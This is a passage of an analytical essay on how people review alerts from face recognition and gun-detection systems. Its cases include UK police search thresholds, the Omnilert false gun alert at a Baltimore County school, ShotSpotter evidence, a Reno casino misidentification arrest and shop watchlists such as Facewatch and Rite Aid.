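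With the higher threshold, investigators lost leads to real offenders, including when the suspect belonged to a group for which the software worked well. The lower threshold restored those leads but put more innocent people on candidate lists, disproportionately from the groups with higher error rates. A separate threshold for each group could in principle even out the errors, but the operator would have to classify every suspect by race and sex before searching, often from a poor image. Replacing the algorithm avoids the problem if the new one is accurate enough, and the Home Office plans to do this with software from the company Idemia.

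The case for the lower threshold rests on human review. A false candidate does no harm if the operator rejects it, or if the investigator looks for other evidence and finds none. The Home Office relayed this argument in the *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, reporting that police were confident that training and established procedures protect the public from the bias. That was a reasonable hope in 2025, but a year later, inspectors had found investigators who did not know that they needed corroboration, and most surveyed users could not remember any recent training. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, which offers little reassurance because the records were so poor.

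The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, also could not test the argument for about a year, because it learned of the bias only in late November 2025, shortly before the NPL's findings became public. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the office earlier, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

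### The regulator's audits

The ICO has since audited police use of live and retrospective face recognition. By August 2026, it had completed audits of five forces and made 107 recommendations. Forces generally complied better with data protection rules in live use than in retrospective use, according to the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*.

The ICO's audit of the Met, published in November 2026, followed the same pattern. It made 11 recommendations on live use and 18 on retrospective use. The three it marked as urgent all concerned retrospective use, as did another 11 that it rated high priority, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The ICO still rated assurance for both uses as "reasonable" overall.

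Auditors found that the Met did not refresh its training for live operations or officially record who had completed it, so Rowley's assurance that trained officers review every alert is difficult to check. In retrospective work, staff said they search the PND only when the Met's own image system returns no match, but the force had not documented the process properly. The order matters because a larger database is more likely to return a convincing lookalike.

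The ICO also could not confirm that investigators were deleting search images on time. HMICFRS found custody photographs on the PND that forces should have deleted. Someone whose photograph should have been deleted can still appear on a candidate list, and a reviewer who looks only at the faces cannot tell.

### Why live use has the better record

Part of the difference comes from how mistakes are counted. The Met knows of ten false alerts because officers usually find out within minutes whether they have the right person. Nobody has a comparable figure for retrospective searches, where an investigator may take weeks to discover a mistake or never discover it. The real gap in accuracy could be larger or smaller than it appears from the available evidence.

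Still, there are good reasons to expect more errors from retrospective searches, the simplest being the number of comparisons. Checking three million faces a year against a watchlist of 15,500 takes about 47 billion comparisons. The PND holds more than 16.5 million facial records, so 300,000 searches of it would take about 5 trillion, more than 100 times as many. If the software, threshold and pictures were as good as in the Met's live operations, ten false alerts would become a little over 1,000 false candidates a year. The estimate is crude because some searches use smaller local databases and errors may not grow in exact proportion, but it gives an idea of how much stricter the threshold has to be. Police leaders lowered the PND's threshold again within weeks of raising it.

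Image quality widens the gap between live and retrospective face recognition. In live operations, officers choose where to put cameras and mostly use custody photographs for the watchlist. In a retrospective search, an investigator has to work with whatever a shop's CCTV or a witness's phone recorded. The Met considers CCTV images too inaccurate for its watchlists, but they are a standard starting point for retrospective searches. Better images would help the human reviewer as well as the software.

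The threshold has the clearest evidence behind it in live use, because the rate of false alerts fell steeply after the Met raised it. The change wasn't a controlled experiment, and nobody has published figures that separate the effect of the higher threshold from the effects of better images or different locations. Essex Police paused its live face recognition operations after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

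The officers' visual check of the images stopped at most four of ten false alerts from becoming encounters, and the identity check resolved the rest. The identity check works in live use because the officer only has to establish who the person is. If a court has issued a warrant for a man, the police already have grounds to arrest him, and a passport can show on the spot whether they have stopped the right man. After a retrospective search, the suspect's name is usually not in dispute. The investigator has to find out whether the suspect is the person in the footage, which a passport cannot show. Work records, phone data or a witness who knew the culprit might, but these take hours or days to obtain, while the software's match is already in the file.

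Investigators usually have those hours and street officers don't, but the faster procedure still has the better record because its reviewers can get independent information almost immediately and are expected to ask for it. The same expectation formally applies to retrospective searches. To enforce it, police forces would have to require investigators to record the other evidence before an arrest, and supervisors would have to refuse to proceed without it.

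### The planned law

No statute specifically governs police face recognition in England and Wales. Forces rely on common-law powers, data protection law and their own policies. The government promised legislation in May 2026, and in November it set out what it intends to include in a Police Reform Bill. The law would require operations to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and police would have to show through independent testing that the software does not discriminate by age, sex or race. A new oversight body could pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The body would also be consulted on a code of practice. Some of the rules would extend to private companies.

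A power to pause would be useful in a case like the PND's, where police chiefs could lower a threshold on their own authority without the data protection regulator knowing about the bias. The power would work only if the oversight body learned of the problem in time. According to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*, William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked whether the new body would have enough money and expertise, and which safeguards would be in the law rather than the code. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when police breach them.

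HMICFRS made 16 recommendations of its own, several of which would apply more directly to the reviewers. It wants every force to have a policy on retrospective searches by mid-2027, and national training for investigators to include guidance on these searches. It also wants forces to collect data on what the searches lead to by the end of 2027, and the Home Office to have a national face recognition system running by then, with mandatory training for its users.

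The bill had not reached Parliament when Webster commented on it. The Met plans to have cameras on street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 and to extend them to other parts of London from 2027. The government has promised to pay for 40 more camera vans around the country.

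## Gun and gunshot alerts reviewed in seconds

An officer on a London street can usually resolve a face match by asking the person's name. A possible gun leaves less time for questions, so companies that sell gun detectors have people check each alert within seconds. On 20 October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a gun. Safety staff recognised the mistake within two minutes and cancelled the alert. Seventeen minutes later, police arrived, drew their guns and handcuffed the student.

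### Kenwood, minute by minute

The system, Omnilert Gun Detect, searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert's monitoring staff check what the software flags and forward anything they can't dismiss. Omnilert has advertised that this check can take as little as three seconds, and that two seconds later a response can follow that could include dispatching police and locking doors. In Baltimore County, safety staff in the school system's central office then do a second check, validating or canceling each alert and calling the police if they validate it.

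Taki Allen, 16, and three friends were outside the school after football practice, waiting for a lift home. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The number of recipients comes from a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, as reported by The Banner. The students' lawsuit alleges the 90% score and the dispatch time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

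| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags the object in Allen's hand, with a score of 90%. Omnilert's staff approve the alert. |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out. Fifteen people receive it, five in the school system and ten in the police department. |
| 7:05–7:06 | The school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it. |
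| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours. |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers. |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation after the search, but the school system's timeline and the students' complaint both put it well before. The complaint also alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four students, while CBS News reports that they detained all four and searched one.

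Omnilert's reviewers made the wrong decision, and the three officials caught the error when they looked at the same picture, although a second look often adds little. The officials had a minute or two, while Omnilert says its staff verified and forwarded the image "within seconds".

The principal did not notice the cancellation until after police said they had cleared the grounds. According to The Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The principal also tried to contact safety staff. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation, which came as another text.

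Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that the principal overrode the cancellation. But if the inspector general is right, the principal didn't know about the cancellation, so a rule against overriding one would have made no difference.

### Why the cancellation failed

The school system sent the alarm to all fifteen recipients before its own reviewers had decided whether it was real. Most recipients had no part in that decision and got the alert "for awareness purposes", in the school system's words, but each of them could still make a phone call. All fifteen therefore had to receive and take in the cancellation, because one person who missed it was enough to restart the response.

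The cancellation also had to reach people who were never on the alert list. The principal's report travelled by screenshot and phone call, outside Omnilert's system, to a precinct and then to patrol officers. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved. Ten people in the police department had received the original alert, and a police sergeant had helped to cancel it, but officers were still dispatched.

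The alert also changed as it was passed along. Three officials had rejected it, but by the time the first officer arrived, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer who hears that description has no reason to suspect that it started with a camera. According to the lawsuit, the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* shows several officers looking at the image afterwards and concluding that it looks more like a bag than a weapon.

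The police department said its officers responded proportionally to the information they had at the time. That is a fair defence of the individual officers if they knew only what the dispatcher told them, but a weaker one of the department, which had received the cancellation.

Waiting to notify the other recipients until the central office had decided would have avoided most of this. At Kenwood the wait would have been about two minutes. But staff in the building might lose two minutes they could have used to lock doors or move students. A school could still give staff that time by sending them an alert marked "under review", with the status shown on the image itself so that enlarging the picture doesn't hide it.

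### What has changed since

The school system retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and promised to cover Omnilert alerts in annual safety training. Principals with concerns are now supposed to contact the head of school safety or the head of schools directly. Police reminded school officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the alert in the same format. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations.

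Most of these measures rely on people remembering a rule during an emergency they may never have faced. The school system told investigators that principals were trained in person before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to prove this. The app is more promising because it changes what a hurried person sees.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by one of the groups that represent the students, proposes changes to later steps in the response. Cancellations would enter the police dispatch system automatically, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers would learn that a call had started with an AI alert. The first two measures would have had a good chance of stopping the response at Kenwood even though the principal had missed the text. But the dispatcher would have needed to connect a phone call about a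 person with a weapon to an alert from the same school 13 minutes earlier, either because the caller mentioned the alert or because the software matched the location.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and an order barring the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures. No court has ruled on their allegations.

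Omnilert first said the system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review. After the lawsuit, the company apologised for the fear the students had felt. It said it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The software worked as Omnilert describes, but the company's own reviewers also passed the picture on. The inspector general found that how notifications appeared on a phone could contribute to the mistake.

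### How often an alert needs the police

Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, cites inspector general figures showing that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one flag in 2,500 required a call.

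The lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives goes beyond the evidence, because some of them showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert can be worth checking even if it doesn't justify sending police. But the 1% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to call them. The software's 90% score, if the complaint reports it correctly, was a poor guide to whether Kenwood needed armed officers.

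Engel puts false alerts in the county at 12 a day. If they are spread evenly over 165 schools, a principal gets a false alert about every two weeks, and an alert that requires police less than once in three and a half years. A principal with so little practice at real cases may take every alert seriously or stop reading them. Sending principals fewer alerts would help with both problems.

Omnilert could reduce the number of false alerts by raising the threshold, at the risk of missing guns. In January 2025 its system was running at Antioch High School in Nashville when a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl, and a lawsuit alleges that the software failed to detect the handgun before he fired. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that an AI detection system in one district identified six real firearms. Finding six guns would justify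 a great many false alerts if an official only has to glance at a screen for each one, but far fewer if each one brings armed police.

### ShotSpotter: one minute to classify a bang

ShotSpotter, a product of the California company SoundThinking, detects gunfire with microphones on roofs and lampposts. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a sensor that is 340 metres further from a bang picks it up a second later. The difference in arrival time between two sensors places the source somewhere on a curve. With three or more sensors, software calculates the location from where the curves cross. Other software estimates whether the sound was gunfire, fireworks or something else.

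A reviewer at the company then has a target of 60 seconds to send the alert to police or dismiss it. The reviewer can listen to the recordings, look at the shape of the sound wave and see which sensors picked it up. For *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* (2023), Garance Burke and Michael Tarm of the Associated Press obtained the company's operating guide, which gave reviewers wide discretion to overrule the software and listed a wave shaped like a Christmas tree lying on its side as one sign of gunfire. Reviewers have no video or witness, so they spend the time examining the same sound more closely.

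Analysts can also reclassify a sound much later, when police or prosecutors ask for a detailed report. *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI* (Todd Feathers, Vice, 2021) describes a 2016 case in Rochester, New York, in which the software attributed a noise to a helicopter. After police contacted the company, an analyst identified four gunshots, the number an officer had fired at Silvon Simmons. The police asked the company to look for more, and the analyst found a fifth, which supported the police claim that Simmons had fired first. A jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder, and the judge later threw out his conviction on a gun charge, citing the unreliability of the ShotSpotter evidence.

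The first reviewer has only a minute but usually knows nothing about any suspect. An analyst who reviews the recording later has more time, which should make the review better, but may know what the police hope to find. Giving the recording to a second analyst without the request attached would allow a longer review without that knowledge.

### The prosecution of Michael Williams

On the night of 31 May 2020, Michael Williams drove a wounded passenger, Safarian Herring, to a Chicago hospital. Williams said Herring had asked him for a lift and someone in another car had shot Herring. Herring died two days later. Police arrested Williams for murder that August, and prosecutors alleged he had fired the shot inside his own car. According to *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*, a 2021 Associated Press investigation, the main evidence was a silent video of the car and a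 ShotSpotter alert.

The software had first labelled the sound as fireworks, and a reviewer changed the label to gunfire. The original alert gave an address about a mile from where prosecutors said the shooting happened, while a later report gave a location near Williams's car. His lawyers argued that the company had changed its findings to fit the case and asked the judge to examine whether the method was scientifically reliable. Prosecutors responded by withdrawing the ShotSpotter evidence. In July 2021 the judge dismissed the case at their request for lack of evidence, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail.

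SoundThinking, then called ShotSpotter, denies altering anything for the police. It says that the reviewer relabelled the sound within the first minute, as part of the normal process, and that the coordinates in the original alert were right. It also says the distant street address was the official address of the large park that contained those coordinates.

The company's reply answers the accusation of tampering fairly well, but the alert would have been weak evidence against Williams even if every detail in it were correct. Williams himself said that somebody had fired a gun beside his car. A recording of a shot at that time and place fits both his story and the prosecution's, so it does little to help choose between them. It fits the prosecution's slightly less well, because the company designed ShotSpotter to detect gunfire outdoors. Other evidence, such as a weapon or gunshot residue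 inside the car, might have settled the matter.

### What the audits counted

Two public audits examined what police found after ShotSpotter alerts. The City of Chicago's Office of Inspector General published *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* in August 2021, and New York City's comptroller published an audit of the NYPD's contract in June 2024.

| Auditor | Alerts examined | What police found |
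|---|---|---|
| Chicago's inspector general | 41,830 with a recorded outcome, January 2020 to May 2021 | Evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 (10.9%) |
| New York City's comptroller | 940 in June 2023 | 122 confirmed shootings (13%), 47 unfounded (5%), 771 unconfirmed (82%) |

Neither audit shows that close to 90% of the alerts were false, because someone can fire a gun without leaving evidence for an officer to find. A revolver keeps its spent cartridge cases, cases from other guns can get lost in long grass or be picked up by the shooter, and witnesses may not want to talk. In New York, police could confirm 13% of the alerts as gunfire and rule out 5%, so the true share may be anywhere from 13% to 95%.

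The company prefers to cite a 97% accuracy rate calculated by consultants it hired. They counted an alert as an error when a police customer reported one. An officer who searches and finds nothing has little reason to report an error and usually can't know whether there was one. The consultants therefore counted nearly all unconfirmed alerts as correct, while critics who say ShotSpotter is wrong 90% of the time count nearly all of them as false.

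Better evidence would come from comparing alerts with an independent record of the same moment, such as street camera footage or emergency calls from people who heard the noise. Firing guns at known places and times can measure how many shots the system misses, but not how often it reports a firework or a backfiring car as gunfire.

An officer driving to one of these alerts had roughly a one-in-eight chance of finding proof of a shooting, whatever the true number of shots. The Chicago audit also linked 1,056 alerts to police stops, and found that some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. If some of those alerts were false, people who lived nearby came under suspicion because of the system's errors.

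### How strong a response the evidence supports

In under a minute, a reviewer can tell whether a picture shows something shaped like a gun or whether a noise resembles gunfire. That is enough to rule out obvious mistakes, and Omnilert's 96% suggests that most mistakes are obvious. The reviewer can't tell who fired a shot, and may not be able to tell from a single blurred frame whether an object is a weapon. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* (Jacobs) reports another failure of human review. Analysts at the vendor, ZeroEyes, are supposed to confirm each alert before it leaves the company, but this one still sent a middle school into lockdown.

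American law only partly settles what police may do after an alert. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous call saying a teenager at a bus stop was carrying a gun did not justify searching him. The Court refused to make a general exception for firearms, but it left room for searches in schools based on weaker information. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car leaving the scene of a ShotSpotter alert. The court also relied on emergency calls and other facts, and it doubted that one alert alone would have been enough.

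There is a strong case for speed when the gun is real, because a school that waits for certainty before doing anything will sometimes wait too long. In an FBI study of active shooter incidents between 2000 and 2013, 23 of the 63 incidents with a known duration ended within two minutes. The review that correctly cleared Allen could have lasted as long as one of those attacks.

Most of the useful early steps don't require certainty. Someone can look at the live camera within seconds, and a mistaken look does almost no harm. Locking doors on a false alert frightens children and interrupts lessons, but many parents would accept that a few times a year. At Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, an Omnilert alert a few weeks after the one at Kenwood led a police supervisor to request a search of the property while staff moved students to a supervised area, according to the AI Incident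 Database.

Sending an officer is also reasonable on weak evidence, if the officer's first task is to look from a safe distance. A dispatcher can keep checking while the car is on its way. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's call and the first officer's arrival, enough time to ask the central office about the alert or study the picture without delaying the officer. The alert was 13 minutes old when the principal called, so the live camera would have been a better guide than the screenshot.

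But patrol cars sent to weak alerts are unavailable elsewhere. In *Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that after ShotSpotter arrived in a Chicago police district, police took about a minute longer to dispatch officers to the most urgent emergency calls and about two minutes longer to arrive. Responding to every alert at full speed can therefore delay help for a caller who is certain that something is wrong.

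Police need much better evidence before they point guns at people, because a mistake at that stage can kill someone. Pointing a gun is dangerous even when the alert is correct. In March 2021 Chicago officers answered a ShotSpotter alert for shots that a man had fired. One of them chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo, who had been with the man, and shot him dead less than a second after the boy dropped a gun.

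The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argues that an AI alert alone should never justify a stop or search, and that police should not detain students merely for being near someone in the picture. The second rule would have protected Allen's three friends. The first is too broad if it covers the image as well as the software's classification. The officers at Kenwood who looked at the image saw a bag, but a sharp picture of a student carrying a rifle into school is good evidence whether a person or software noticed it, and an officer who has looked at it can act on it.

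## Exclusion from casinos and shops after a face match

When a casino or shop gets an alert from its face recognition system, someone has to find out who the person is, and a driving licence is usually enough to establish that. In September 2023, a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a visitor to a man it had banned. A police officer arrested the visitor even though his licence showed a different name.

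### Jason Killinger at the Peppermill

Security guards stopped Jason Killinger, a long-haul truck driver, as he was leaving the Peppermill casino. Facial recognition software had matched him to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. In Nevada, anyone who returns to a property after the owner has warned them to stay away commits a misdemeanour, so a business can call the police to enforce a private ban. Police officer Richard Jager came to the casino.

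Killinger was carrying several identity documents, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. One was a Nevada licence with his photograph that met the federal Real ID standard, which requires a state to check proof of identity before issuing the card. In body camera footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino*, Jager suggests that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger running around". Jager was right, but he also thought the two men were "strikingly similar" and pointed out that the software had reported a 100% match.

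Jager phoned his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, for advice because the face match conflicted with the documents. DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so that police could check his fingerprints against the Western Identification Network, a shared fingerprint system. Jager replied that he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state agency that issues driving licences. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1311* (2025), Killinger spent 11 hours in custody, several of them in handcuffs, before his fingerprints showed that he was the wrong man.

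### Why the call to the sergeant didn't help

Jager noticed the conflict and escalated it, as a good review procedure would require. But in the published accounts of the call, DeSantis contributed only his authority and no information about who Killinger was. The fingerprints were independent evidence and did clear Killinger, but police needed that evidence before arresting him, and they arrested him to get it.

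DeSantis could have asked Jager to look up both names the police had, one from the casino's ban and one from the licence. If each name had its own licence record and photograph, the records would probably have shown two different people. The casino might also have noted the banned man's date of birth or height. Some police forces carry portable fingerprint readers, which give the same kind of evidence without a trip to jail. Nevada law lets an officer with reasonable suspicion detain someone for up to 60 minutes to establish their identity, which should have been long enough for a records check.

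Police do meet people with fake licences, so Jager had some reason to doubt the card. But if, as he theorised, a corrupt official had put a false identity into the state's records, no document or records check could have cleared Killinger. The theory was also far-fetched given how minor the supposed offence was: returning to a casino where he had once fallen asleep.

Killinger was already leaving when the guards stopped him, so the casino did not need an arrest to get him off the premises. Jager could have noted the details on the licence, let him go and investigated the next day. If Killinger had turned out to be the banned man, the police would have lost very little.

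### How often the casino's alerts were wrong

Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that the casino's security director testified to about 10% false positives, while a former guard put the figure nearer 50%. Some of the false alerts the guard described had scores of 100%. Both figures are personal estimates, and the two people may have been counting different things. The guard might have included every alert that staff dismissed at a glance, while the director might have remembered only the ones that led to a mistaken approach.

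If both figures are shares of all alerts, then before anyone looked at the licence there was a 90% chance that Killinger was the banned man on the director's figure, and a 50% chance on the guard's. If 95 in 100 innocent visitors carry their own licence and 1 in 100 banned people carries a convincing one in another name (both numbers are invented), the licence divides the odds by 95. The chance then falls to about 9% on the director's figure and 1% on the guard's. Even if one banned person in ten had such a licence, the chance would be only about 49% on the director's figure.

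The 100% score doesn't rescue the arrest if the guard is right that the wrong people sometimes got it too.

In court filings, the city's lawyers suggested that police considered the casino's software "so reliable" that officers asked the Peppermill to help them identify suspects, but software that is wrong one time in ten can still supply useful leads. Jager testified that officers customarily accepted face matches from reputable businesses as identification. Biometric Update reports that the department had no policy on the technology.

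Police in Reno and neighbouring Sparks solved 38% of cases before they had access to face recognition, more than 53% while they had it in 2023 and 2024, and 45% after they lost it in 2025, according to police documents cited in Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*. Privacy advocates replied that many other things affect these rates. American police usually count a case as solved once they have arrested and charged someone, so a wrongful arrest can also raise the rate.

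### The detective's report and the case against the city

A prosecutor and a detective later reviewed the arrest. The detective testified that she had concluded Jager wrongly jailed Killinger, and that her supervisor ordered her not to write a report. If that is true, the department chose not to record a mistake it could have learned from, even though other officers were still being called to the same casino about the same kind of alert.

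Killinger's lawyers allege that Reno police have made thousands of unlawful arrests on the basis of face matches. One of their filings cites casino records covering nearly 1,000 people a year, according to Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*. Most of the people flagged may well have been the banned customers they were matched to, but an arrest without probable cause is unlawful even if the match is correct.

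Killinger settled with the casino and continued his suit against Jager. In a deposition in January 2026, Jager took full responsibility and said that an arrest based on face recognition needed corroboration, which he did not have. He has since attended a training session and says he would not make the same decision again. That is some evidence that training would have helped, although he said it after learning that Killinger was innocent.

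In late March 2026, Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant over its failure to train officers. She also granted Jager qualified immunity for the arrest itself, Our Town Reno reports, but other claims against him continue. The detective in *Osorio* did not get that immunity at an early stage of his case. A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but it isn't automatically liable for what its officers do. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), Killinger has to show that the city was deliberately indifferent to the need for training and that this indifference caused the violation. Jager's testimony about the department's custom helps Killinger show this.

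Du's ruling only added the city to the case. By October, the parties were arguing over a motion for partial summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide part of a case without a trial. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have filed a brief supporting Killinger.

The question of how far police may rely on a business's face match also arises outside casinos. Security staff at an Oklahoma military base detained Kimberlee Williams on warrants that Maryland police had sought after a bank investigator's tip. In a letter about her case, the ACLU (2026) argues that a face search followed only by a visual comparison is "categorically insufficient" for an arrest. Police often have good reason to trust a business's report of what its employees saw, but a guard who passes on a match hasn't seen the person do anything, and the police seldom know how often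 the system is wrong.

### Watchlists in British shops

A British shopper in Killinger's position would probably have been made to leave the shop. A shop in England can ask a customer to leave without giving a reason, as long as it doesn't discriminate unlawfully. Anyone who refuses becomes a trespasser, and staff may use reasonable force to remove them, but simply being in a shop after a ban is normally a civil matter, not a crime. Staff can detain someone they reasonably suspect of stealing, but an alert alone is weak grounds for this because it concerns something the person allegedly did on an earlier visit.

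Facewatch, a British company, runs a watchlist for chains including Home Bargains and Sainsbury's, which began a trial in 2025. Shop staff who believe they have seen a theft upload a picture of the person with an account of the incident, and Facewatch can share the entry with other subscribers in the area. When a camera finds a match, a Facewatch reviewer checks it before the shop gets an alert. The New York Times reported in 2023 that these reviewers were "super-recognisers" and had only seconds for each match. Shop staff then decide whether to watch the customer, offer help or ask the person to leave.

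Three shoppers have been through this wrongly, each because of a different mistake.

| Shopper | What happened | Where the mistake was |
|---|---|---|
| "Sara", reported in 2024 | Home Bargains staff searched her bag and told her that she was banned from every shop using the system | Facewatch matched her to someone else |
| Danielle Horan, 2025 | Staff made her leave two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester | Her own face was on the list, because of a false accusation of theft |
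| Warren Rajah, 2026 | Staff made him leave a Sainsbury's in south London | Staff approached him instead of the customer in the alert |

Facewatch advertises an accuracy of 99.98%. If this means that 2 alerts in 10,000 are wrong, it is far better than the Met's record of about 1 wrong alert in 208. If it means that the system wrongly flags 2 in every 10,000 customers, a shop with 10,000 visits a week would get two false alerts in that time. If five people on the list also came in and were flagged, two of the shop's seven alerts would be wrong. Under either reading, the figure measures how accurately the software matches faces, so it wouldn't count what happened to Horan, whom the software recognised correctly, or to Rajah, whom it hadn't flagged.

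Horan's case is the most worrying of the three because the mistake was in the accusation against her, which better face-matching software would not have corrected. She was accused of taking about £10 worth of toilet rolls on 8 May 2025, but her bank records showed that she had paid for them. Staff first made her leave a shop on 24 May, so there had been 16 days to compare the footage with the till records. Her watchlist entry also seems inconsistent with an earlier undertaking by Facewatch. When the Information Commissioner's Office finished investigating the company in March 2023, it said that Facewatch had agreed to concentrate on repeat offenders and people who commit significant offences.

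### How a shopper appeals

Staff told Rajah to take the matter up with Facewatch. The company asked him for a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport before it confirmed that he was not in its database. He therefore had to give personal documents to a company that had no record of him because Sainsbury's staff had made a mistake. Sainsbury's apologised, offered him a £75 voucher and said the technology was not at fault.

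Horan had to contact both companies before she learned what she was supposed to have stolen. Under British data protection law, people can ask an organisation what it holds about them, ask it to correct mistakes, and complain to the Information Commissioner if it refuses. These rights help, but someone who learns of the entry only when a manager tells them to leave has already suffered much of the harm. Facewatch would often struggle to warn people in advance, since a shop may have a picture of a suspected thief but no name or address.

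A manager could have cleared Rajah in the shop by opening the alert and comparing the picture with the man in front of them, which takes less than a minute and needs no passport. The same check would have made things worse for Horan, because the picture was of her. She needed someone who had not made the original accusation to look at the footage and the till records. A shop could suspend the ban during that review.

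Shops have a reason to keep confrontations short. The British Retail Consortium counted more than 2,000 incidents a day of violence and abuse against shop workers in the year to August 2024. A manager who believes a customer is a violent thief won't want to discuss evidence in an aisle. But if the customer is calm and offers identification, quickly checking the alert is probably safer than arguing with them about leaving.

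### Rite Aid and the safeguards that came too late

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 without reasonable precautions. Rite Aid had added tens of thousands of people to its database, often using poor images from security cameras or employees' phones. After an alert, staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

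The FTC said that Rite Aid's face recognition system had produced thousands of false matches, and that the company had neither tested its accuracy before using it nor tracked its errors afterwards. In less than a week, a single picture on the watchlist set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle, more shops than one person could have visited in that time. An employee looking at one alert in one shop had no way to notice this, but a weekly list of the pictures with the most alerts would have revealed it with very little work.

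Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order that banned it from using face recognition for security for five years. The order also set conditions for any similar system in the future:

- test its accuracy and the risk of harm to customers, and stop using it if the company cannot control those risks
- train the employees who operate it
- tell people when the company adds them to a watchlist or acts against them because of an alert, and explain how to complain
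- investigate complaints and reply to them

Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, so we can't learn how well these conditions would have worked there. They don't bind other companies, but they show what the FTC may expect. Notice and a reply to complaints would have helped Horan most, since she could have produced her bank records after the first accusation. The testing requirement matters more for Killinger's case, because the Peppermill would have had a measured error rate to give the police instead of two witnesses' figures that differ by a factor of five.

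### How much evidence a ban needs

The usual argument for a lower threshold is that a mistaken ban does much less harm than a mistaken arrest. A customer turned away from one shop can go to another and is not locked up. The shop avoids a theft, and perhaps an assault on its staff. Let B be the benefit of excluding the right person, H the harm of excluding the wrong one, and p the chance that the person is the right one. Excluding people does more good than harm when p is greater than H / (H + B). This threshold is 50% if the harm equals the benefit, and 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit, as it easily could be with an arrest.

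Sharing a ban between shops increases both the benefit of excluding a thief and the harm of excluding an innocent person, but it probably increases the harm more. Most shops on a shared list gain little because the thief would never have visited them. An innocent person may lose access to every supermarket or pharmacy within reach, which is much worse than losing one because they have nowhere else to go. If sharing multiplies the harm by ten and the benefit by three, a 50% threshold rises to 77%. These multipliers are also invented, and the harm multiplier would be higher for a rural customer without a car than for someone in central London.

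Shared watchlists are a reason to set an evidence threshold for exclusion, because they spread one employee's accusation to businesses that saw nothing and cannot judge it. A serious objection to any threshold is that owners can generally exclude people on a hunch, just as an AI company can close a user's account under its own terms, and it seems odd to require more evidence from a shop because it uses a camera. But a shopkeeper who acts on a hunch excludes the customer from only one shop and loses their business.

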